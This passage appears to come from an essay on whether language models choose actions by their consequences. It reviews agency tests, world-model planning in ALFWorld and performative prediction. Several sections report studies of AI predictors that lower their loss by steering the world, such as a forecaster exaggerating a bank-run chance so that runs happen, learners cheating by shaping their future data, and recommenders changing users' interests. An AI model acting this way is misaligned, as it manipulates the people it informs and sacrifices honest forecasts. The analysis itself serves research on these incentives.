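This reaction to a changed rule is the basis of a general test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change how they choose their actions if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

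Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25 per cent of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, going left becomes better. The mouse passes the test if it switches to going left once it has had the chance to learn of the change.

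A further experiment can show what the mouse is after. Suppose finding cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The roof over Beth's walk is the same kind of test, since she stops taking an umbrella once it makes no difference to whether she gets wet.

The result depends on what counts as the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat goes on switching it as before, so the thermostat alone fails. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, for systems trained by reward, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but in general not the finished policy, because its weights no longer change.

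For language models, this gives different answers in different cases:

| System | If its outputs began to have different effects |
|---|---|
| Base model during pretraining | The training text stays the same, so the weights come out the same |
| Model during training by reward | Rewards change, and the outputs follow after enough trials |
| The same model with its weights frozen | The outputs stay the same unless something in the text reveals the change |
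| Frozen model with a program that searches over its forecasts | The choice changes as soon as the forecasts do |

Kenton and colleagues count even a critic, a network that only predicts how much reward an action will earn, as an agent, because its training would produce different predictions if the predictions affected its score differently. By the same reasoning, pretraining adapts to the effect of the network's forecasts on the log loss. If developers replaced the log loss with a rule that rewarded overconfidence, they would get an overconfident network. But because the training text is fixed, pretraining does not adapt to the effect the network's sentences would have on a reader.

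Training by reward does adapt a model to effects outside the network. Suppose a model learns to use a computer, and the command that used to list files starts deleting them. If the model loses reward whenever files disappear, further training will make it less likely to issue that command.

The frozen model is the hardest to judge, because a user can tell it about the change. If a prompt mentions that the command now deletes files and the model stops using it, this is weak evidence that the model is choosing by predicted consequences. A base model would also make the command less likely, since people tend not to type a command they know will delete their files. A better test would use a change that most writers ignore, or one with effects so unusual that no writer has had to deal with them.

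Adding a search procedure removes some of this doubt. A program lists several commands, has the model forecast the result of each, scores the results against a goal and runs the best one. If the forecast for one command changes from a list of files to an empty folder, the program picks another without any change to the model's weights. The combination of model and program passes the test, since the model supplies the forecasts and the program ranks them and chooses based on the ranking. If the model has no information about the change, the program will choose wrongly, as would a person who didn't know about it.

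### Picking one of four actions

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, built a system of this kind for ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks that Che and colleagues used. It has three parts, all made by further training of the same Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The policy proposes actions, the world model forecasts what the game will print next, and the critic estimates the policy's chance of eventually completing the task from a given state. In the selection experiment, each step went as follows:

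1. The policy sampled four actions.
2. The world model forecast the next observation for each different action among the four.
3. The critic estimated the chance of success from each forecast state.
4. The program carried out the action with the highest estimate.

The researchers compared this with simpler ways of choosing, using the same policy on 274 games. To find out how well it could work with perfect forecasts, they also ran each candidate action for one step in a copy of the game and gave the critic the true result.

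| How the agent chose | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| One sampled action | 54.4 |
| Majority vote among the four | 56.9 |
| Value of the next state, forecast by the model before training on the game | 61.7 |
| Value of the next state, forecast by the trained world model | 66.4 |
| Value of the true next state | 70.4 |

Better forecasts led to more completed tasks, so the choice depended on the forecasts, as the fourth condition requires. A majority vote, which picks the action the policy proposes most often, gained much less. The agent also did more than spot actions that would complete the task at once. When it used the true result only to find such actions, and otherwise took the majority vote, it completed 59.5 per cent of the tasks.

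Much of the benefit of seeing the true result came from newly revealed objects, such as the contents of a cupboard. When the researchers deleted these objects from the true observation, success fell to 59.1 per cent. The world model's forecasts exactly matched 99.7 per cent of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 per cent of those that revealed something new. The forecasts also did not update the list of available actions after the step. With the true observation and the same outdated list, the agent completed 65.3 per cent of tasks, about as many as with the forecasts.

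The critic was surprisingly inaccurate. Among 195 pairs of actions whose estimated chances of success differed, it put 57 per cent in the right order, when guessing would give 50. It did better when its own estimates for the two actions were far apart, getting 71 per cent right in the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps. In 12 pairs, one action had led to success in all three trials and the other in none, and the critic got 11 of those right. The gain therefore probably came from a minority of steps where the choice mattered a lot.

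Gao and colleagues' program forces the choice to depend on the forecasts, which practice at forecasting did not do for the models in Che and colleagues' audit. *WMLLM*, in which a model forecasts the result of its own proposal before submitting it, is an intermediate case. The model makes only one forecast at a time, so it doesn't choose among forecast outcomes, and a poor proposal with an accurate forecast still gets part of the reward. This training may still improve the proposals, since the same network produces both the proposals and the forecasts.

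Ranking next states by the policy's chance of success can repeat the mistake from the card game. A critic trained on random players' games would estimate a 1/4 chance of winning after opening with a diamond and 1/2 after a heart, so the program would open with a heart. But a player who picked every card by the critic's estimates would follow a diamond with two more and win. The critic has to learn from the games of the player who is choosing the cards, and some of those games have to begin with a diamond. Gao and colleagues' full training method partly addresses this by updating the critic as the policy improves.

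### Stored answers

The complete method uses the forecasts only during training. In a preliminary test, the researchers had the policy play 500 new games and, at each of 8,042 decisions, marked the action that the world model and critic rated highest. They then trained the policy briefly on these marks, without any reward from the game. Playing alone, the policy raised its completion rate from 57.1 to 65.3 per cent. After the same amount of training on majority-vote marks, its rate was 56.9 per cent. The complete method, which also uses the game's rewards, reached 87.5 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning with about as many game steps.

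So most of the benefit of looking ahead ended up in a policy that acts without a separate world model or critic, because other networks had compared the consequences in advance. This gives a sceptic a good argument about reward training in general. It makes outputs that earned a reward more likely, and after enough training the right response may come out without any forecast, just as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. On this view, a chatbot trained on human ratings has a large stock of responses that worked, and the choosing took place during training.

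A stock of responses can't cover situations that never came up in training, but an agent might handle them with a general rule instead of a forecast. Gao and colleagues report that their trained policy more often completes the steps that a task requires before it puts an object away. An agent could do this by forecasting that putting a dirty plate in the cabinet would fail the task, or by following a rule that washing comes before storing.

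Another reply is that training rewards whatever produces good responses, and forecasting may be part of that. A network that works out what a command will do can respond well to many more commands than one that stores an answer for each. It might do this internally or in the reasoning that many current models write out before answering. That reasoning can list options and compare their consequences. Reward training doesn't rule out such forecasting or guarantee it.

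Researchers could adapt the rat experiments to test this. They could train an agent until it reliably uses one command to fetch a report and another to fetch a price list. They could then let it learn, from a separate text that mentions neither command, that the report is full of errors, and see which command it chooses next, before it has fetched anything else. An agent with stored responses would go on as before. An agent that forecast the result of each command would avoid the one that fetches the report, as Rescorla's rats avoided whichever action had earned the spoiled food. Researchers should also vary the length of training, because the rats' behaviour became habitual with practice, and reward training involves a great deal of practice.

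### What a general agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. This world model is an estimate of how likely each action, taken in each state, is to lead to any given next state. The result limits how far the sceptic can go.

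The environment must meet these conditions:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The agent can see which state it is in.
- Every state is reachable from every other.
- The probabilities don't change over time.

The agent receives a goal along with the history and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action. Goals can be sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report it". For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed with at least $1 - \delta$ times the probability that the best possible agent would. If $p$ is the true probability that some action in some state leads to a particular next state, the agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ with

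$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's grip holds 70 per cent of the time, and an observer wants to learn this from the robot's choices alone. She gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press the left button and then have the grip hold at most $r$ times in ten tries, or press the right button and have it hold more than $r$ times. The robot can't control whether the grip holds, so its best choice is the button for the likelier outcome. When $r$ is 6, the probability of more than six successes is 0.65, and a perfect agent presses the right button. When $r$ is 7, the probability of at most seven successes is 0.62, and it presses the left one. The observer sees the switch at 7 and infers that the grip holds about seven times in ten.

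An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or late, so the error depends on $\delta$. If the agent falls up to 10 per cent short of the best, the bound on the error for the grip is 0.22 at a depth of 11 subgoals and 0.07 at 101. The error for a rare event can still be large relative to its probability, so such an agent may know little about rare events.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The environment was very small, but the result suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

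They also proved that an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action need not have such a model. It can be perfect at every goal of that type, and still no one could infer anything definite about any single probability from its choices. This is because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely each result is.

A chatbot whose tokens come from a sampler does not meet the condition that the agent always responds in the same way. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes that condition for agents that fall short of the best by less than half. The limit is needed because an agent that pressed one of the two buttons at random would win the bet half the time whatever the grip was like, so an agent allowed to fall short by half could manage without knowing anything. Cifuentes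 also extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to agents that can handle a smaller range of goals.

The sceptic can accept all of this, because Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The observer extracts the probabilities by comparing many of the agent's responses. An agent with a stored response to every bet would contain the same information, spread over its responses, without ever forecasting how often the grip would hold. The result does rule out an agent that does well at a wide range of long tasks but whose behaviour carries no information about what its actions do.

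It's also unclear how closely a language model fits the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem. The people it talks to change over time and don't have a short list of states, and nobody has shown that a language model falls short by less than half on every long goal. The theorem also shows only that a competent agent must have a model of its environment. Even if a base model could correctly forecast the result of every possible command, the theorem would give no reason to expect it to choose the command that serves a goal.

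## When a model's outputs change what it later sees

Sutton's remark that predicting tokens doesn't influence them is true of pretraining, where the text already exists. It stops being true once people use the finished model, because they paste its answers into web pages and act on its advice, and some of the resulting text may end up in a later model's training data. Researchers disagree about whether this makes language models more than passive predictors. Two of the main parties to the dispute start from the same theory of the brain, active inference.

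Active inference extends predictive coding from perception to action. On this theory, an organism has one model that predicts its sensations, and it can remove a mismatch between prediction and sensation in two ways. A review of the 2022 textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes them as "changing one's mind to fit the world" and "changing the world to fit the model". Suppose a woman's body predicts a temperature of 37 degrees and she starts to get cold. Her body keeps the prediction, and she shivers and puts on a coat until it is true again. According to *A tale of two densities*, the model therefore works as a control system, which the organism uses to select courses of action that keep it in states it can survive.

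A prediction of this type is really a goal. A doctor forecasting the body temperature of someone lost in the snow might say 34 degrees, but the body keeps predicting 37 whatever the evidence, because that is the temperature it needs. By contrast, pretraining fits a language model's probabilities to the evidence, which is the text.

### Passive by nature, or only so far

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue that living things differ from generative AI because an organism's model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of its own actions. If the model is wrong about how far the arm will reach, the hand misses the cup, so every movement tests the model. Generative AI systems learn passively, without this test, which the group considers essential to genuine understanding.

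Three of them, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, soften the claim a little in a later article, *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025). They allow that a large and varied enough dataset might make agency unnecessary, since it could contain every contingency that matters. They doubt it, though, because a learner that can't experiment is confined to what people already know and have expressed. Their worry is reasonable, since only a player who opened boxes could have told the two versions of the box game apart.

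Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, accept active inference and reply that language models already act. The models' outputs appear on web pages, users carry out the plans they suggest, other software takes their text as input, and people pick up ideas from them. On this view, every token in a conversation is a very small action, and it makes no fundamental difference that the medium is text.

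According to Kulveit and colleagues, language models lack a fast path from their actions back to their perception. Developers were training a new generation of a model about once a year, and what the old one had done in the world mostly didn't reach the new one's training. Kulveit and colleagues compare the training data to overheard conversations that switch every few minutes to a different year and set of speakers. Someone who learned about the world this way would find it hard to notice her own effect on it.

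They predict two effects if the path became faster. First, models would become more aware of themselves, in the same way that a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras could find herself on the screens by waving a hand. Second, models would develop a drive to change the world to match their predictions. This drive would come from the ordinary objective of reducing prediction error, without developers trying to make the models more like agents.

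### Which feedback routes exist

Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways for a model's outputs to get back into training, and they expected each to be tighter than the one before:

1. Developers train the next model on text that the previous one produced, for instance because it is on the internet and nobody filtered it out.
2. Developers use conversations with users to fine-tune later versions of the same model.
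3. The model learns continuously, with its outputs and the users' responses updating the weights as they come in.

The first route exists, and developers sometimes use it on purpose. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024, since revised), a philosophical paper, describes how the company DeepSeek had a large model generate about 800,000 chains of reasoning and trained smaller models on them. But this loop doesn't pass through the world, because the smaller models learn to continue the large model's text, which contains no record of its effect on a reader.

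Training on human ratings is close to the second route, but Kulveit and colleagues count it as only a minimal version because the ratings come from a training exercise rather than the model's later use. A company that trains on its customers' conversations goes further, since those show what people did with an answer, or at least what they typed next.

Standard chatbots don't use the third route. Barandiaran and Almendros explain that the weights stay fixed until the next round of training, and that the growing text is the only trace of what the network has processed. They compare the network to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Developers now give many models a similar aid by storing summaries for them to read later.

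A model working as an agent gets fast feedback within a session, since a command's output comes back within seconds. Kulveit and colleagues' description of a missing feedback loop has therefore become less true of what a model can see, but it remains largely true of what its weights learn from.

### An objection that feedback doesn't answer

Barandiaran and Almendros doubt that a faster loop alone would make a language model an agent. They rely on three conditions from earlier work by Barandiaran and others. First, an agent produces or sustains itself, which marks it off from its surroundings. Second, its goals or norms come from this self-maintenance, because some things help it continue and others destroy it. Third, it is the source of its interaction with its surroundings. A patient moved by a nurse does not meet this third condition, even if the nurse does exactly what the patient needs.

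A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets all three conditions. A language model, they argue, fails the first because people build and maintain it, and the second because its loss function comes from outside. It partly meets the third, since its output becomes its next input, and tools and stored notes give it more control over what happens next. Tighter feedback would bring it closer to meeting the third condition and let its activity affect the model itself, but developers would still have chosen what counts as an error.

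This may be a good account of what living agents have in common, but it isn't an account of foresight. The bacterium can follow the sugar without forecasting anything, as the amoeba in the 1943 paper follows its source. Conversely, the program that Gao and colleagues built for household games doesn't maintain itself or set its own goals, yet it compares the forecast results of four actions and picks the best. So a language model could fail these conditions and still choose outputs by their consequences. The mathematics of forecasts that affect what they forecast is a better way to find out whether feedback would lead it to do so.

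### Accurate because of the forecast

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a forecast performative if it influences its own target. In their example, a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it estimates a high risk that the customer won't repay a loan. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the forecast helps make itself true. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, its release changes the data, and they fit the model again.

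For a forecast about a single event, let $p$ be the probability that the forecaster announces and $f(p)$ the probability of the event once people have heard the announcement. In Pearl's terms, $f(p)$ is the probability given $do(\text{announce } p)$. There are two quite different things one could ask of the forecast:

- **It is accurate given its own effect.** This means that $p = f(p)$.
- **It has the lowest average loss of all possible forecasts, with their effects included.** This means that $p$ minimises

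$$L(p) = -f(p)\ln p - \big(1-f(p)\big)\ln\big(1-p\big).$$

Perdomo and colleagues call the corresponding models performatively stable and performatively optimal. If the forecast has no influence, $f(p)$ is constant and the two coincide, but otherwise they usually differ.

Suppose that a popular website forecasts every week whether a street party will draw a crowd, and that people like to go where they expect others to be. If the site announces 0.5, a crowd comes with probability 0.5. If it announces 0.95, a crowd comes with probability 0.95. Both forecasts are accurate, but their average losses are very different:

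$$L(0.5) = -0.5\ln 0.5 - 0.5\ln 0.5 = 0.693,$$

$$L(0.95) = -0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 = 0.199.$$

In bits, the unit used in earlier examples, these are 1 and 0.29. The second is lower because a party that nearly always fills up is easier to predict than one that fills up half the time.

If the site has been announcing 0.5, its records contain crowds on half of the evenings, so retraining on them gives 0.5 again. Retraining a site that has been announcing 0.95 likewise gives 0.95. Retraining alone can therefore lead to either forecast, depending on where the site began and how people respond to forecasts between the two. Developers can't tell from the first site's records that 0.95 would have been better, because that site never announced 0.95.

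To have a reason to prefer 0.95, the site needs to forecast what would happen if it announced that number, which is action-conditional prediction, and must base its announcement on that forecast. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains the difference similarly. Stability means that a forecaster did well, in hindsight, on the data it brought about, while optimality requires a comparison with the data a different forecaster would have brought about.

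So a forecaster with a good record may still have influenced the outcomes it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape the data yet make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

### Why ordinary training ignores the better forecast

The derivative of the loss has two parts:

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \underbrace{-\frac{f(p)}{p} + \frac{1-f(p)}{1-p}}_{\text{fit to the outcomes}} + \underbrace{f'(p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}_{\text{effect on the outcomes}}$$

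Ordinary training takes the recorded outcomes as given and adjusts the forecast to them, so it uses only the first part. That part is zero whenever $p = f(p)$, and training stops there. The second part, which measures how the loss would change because people reacted differently, doesn't enter the update. Training can therefore use data about the effects of earlier forecasts for years without automatically producing a drive to make the world predictable, because each update treats those data as fixed.

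Retraining can even raise the loss. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that the only stable point can be the worst one. In a version of their example, a learner picks a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the outcome is $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$. At $\theta = 1$, $z$ is 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. If $z$ stayed at 0.75, the best $\theta$ would be 0.75, so retraining moves $\theta$ there. But $z$ then falls too, and the loss rises to −0.14. Further retraining shrinks $\theta$ toward 0, where the loss is 0, its highest value. Miller and colleagues conclude that a learner has to anticipate its own effects to do better.

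### A forecast of a bank run

A forecaster that did use the second part of the derivative wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money. The chance of a run after an announcement of $p$ is

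$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\left(p-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{3}{5}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{9}{10}\right),$$

which makes three forecasts accurate, namely 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The scoring rule can be the log score, which is the log loss with the sign reversed and so rewards the same forecasts that pretraining does. The table gives the average loss for the accurate forecasts and for the announcement that turns out to have the lowest loss of all.

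| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.252 |

Repeated retraining would end at 10 per cent if the first announcement was below 60 per cent, and at 90 per cent if it was above. A forecaster that chose its announcement to minimize prediction loss would instead announce 97 per cent. A bank run would nearly always follow, although a forecast of 10 per cent would have been accurate and most banks would have survived. The forecaster would also slightly exaggerate the chance of a run, because doing so makes a run more likely and the outcome easier to predict.

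Such forecasters normally exaggerate in this way. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate if it is less than completely certain. When an event has two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, they can design scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they like. They show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. They studied the question because of the proposal to build safe AI systems that only answer questions. Ideally, they would want such a system to ignore its influence on the world.

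The drive Kulveit and colleagues describe is therefore possible in principle, since a predictor can lower its loss by making the world easier to predict. But they infer the drive too quickly from the feedback loop. In an animal, active inference includes a model of what actions do, predictions that stay fixed because the animal needs them to come true, and a process that selects actions to fulfil them. A feedback loop alone supplies only some of the data needed to learn the model.

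### Selection from outside the model

A learner can get the drive without a model of its own influence. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave learners a task in which they could cheat by changing their future data. A learner had to forecast two random numbers that were zero on average, so the best forecast for both was zero. But forecasting above 0.5 for one made the other less variable at the next step, which lowered the later loss.

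Learners that used ordinary gradient descent behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which several learners run in parallel and the worst fifth are periodically replaced with copies of learners from the best fifth. Learners then often adopted the high forecast. Each learner consisted only of its two forecasts, so it couldn't have represented its influence on anything. The high forecast spread because learners that happened to have it did better later, much as storing fat spreads among animals that know nothing about winter.

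A company could set up something similar by accident if it compared several versions of a model after release and kept the one whose forecasts held up best. Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news service, where recommenders trained with the outer loop changed users' interests earlier and faster. They built the simulation so that recommendations changed interests, so the result is about the training method, not how easily real readers change. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own influence, solved the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news service.

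Rewarding a model for the final score of its forecasts could have a similar effect. If the website tried different announcements and training reinforced those that ended with a low loss, the website would gradually settle on 0.95. Similarly, the player in the three-card game improved because retraining kept only the games it had won. In both cases, returning the outputs to the training data would not have been enough without selecting them by their results.

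### What the loop adds

Feedback does add information about the effects of the model's own outputs. This information improved the forecasts in the padlock game, and a fixed body of text cannot be relied on to contain it. *Shared worlds, shared minds* gives the example of a digital sports coach that could learn which advice helps athletes by giving advice and tracking their performance.

The model has to vary what it does, though. A coach that always recommends rest never learns what sprinting would have done, just as the website that always announces 0.5 never learns what announcing 0.95 would have done. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method in which the learner first builds an explicit model of how the world responds to it and then looks for the best choice according to that model. They note that this idea is known in reinforcement learning as model-based planning. The first stage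 needs feedback, and the second is consequence-based selection, which developers have to add or train for.

They also have to decide what to select for. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the need for accuracy from the wish to steer the world toward some outcome, and mentions medical forecasts that doctors make in order to prevent the illness. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it announces a 90 per cent chance of a crash and the driver brakes in time, the forecast has a log loss of 2.3, compared with 0.1 if the cars had collided, so the successful warning scores worse on prediction error. To treat this as a success, the system would have to put the driver's safety above its own accuracy, and feedback about crashes doesn't supply that preference.
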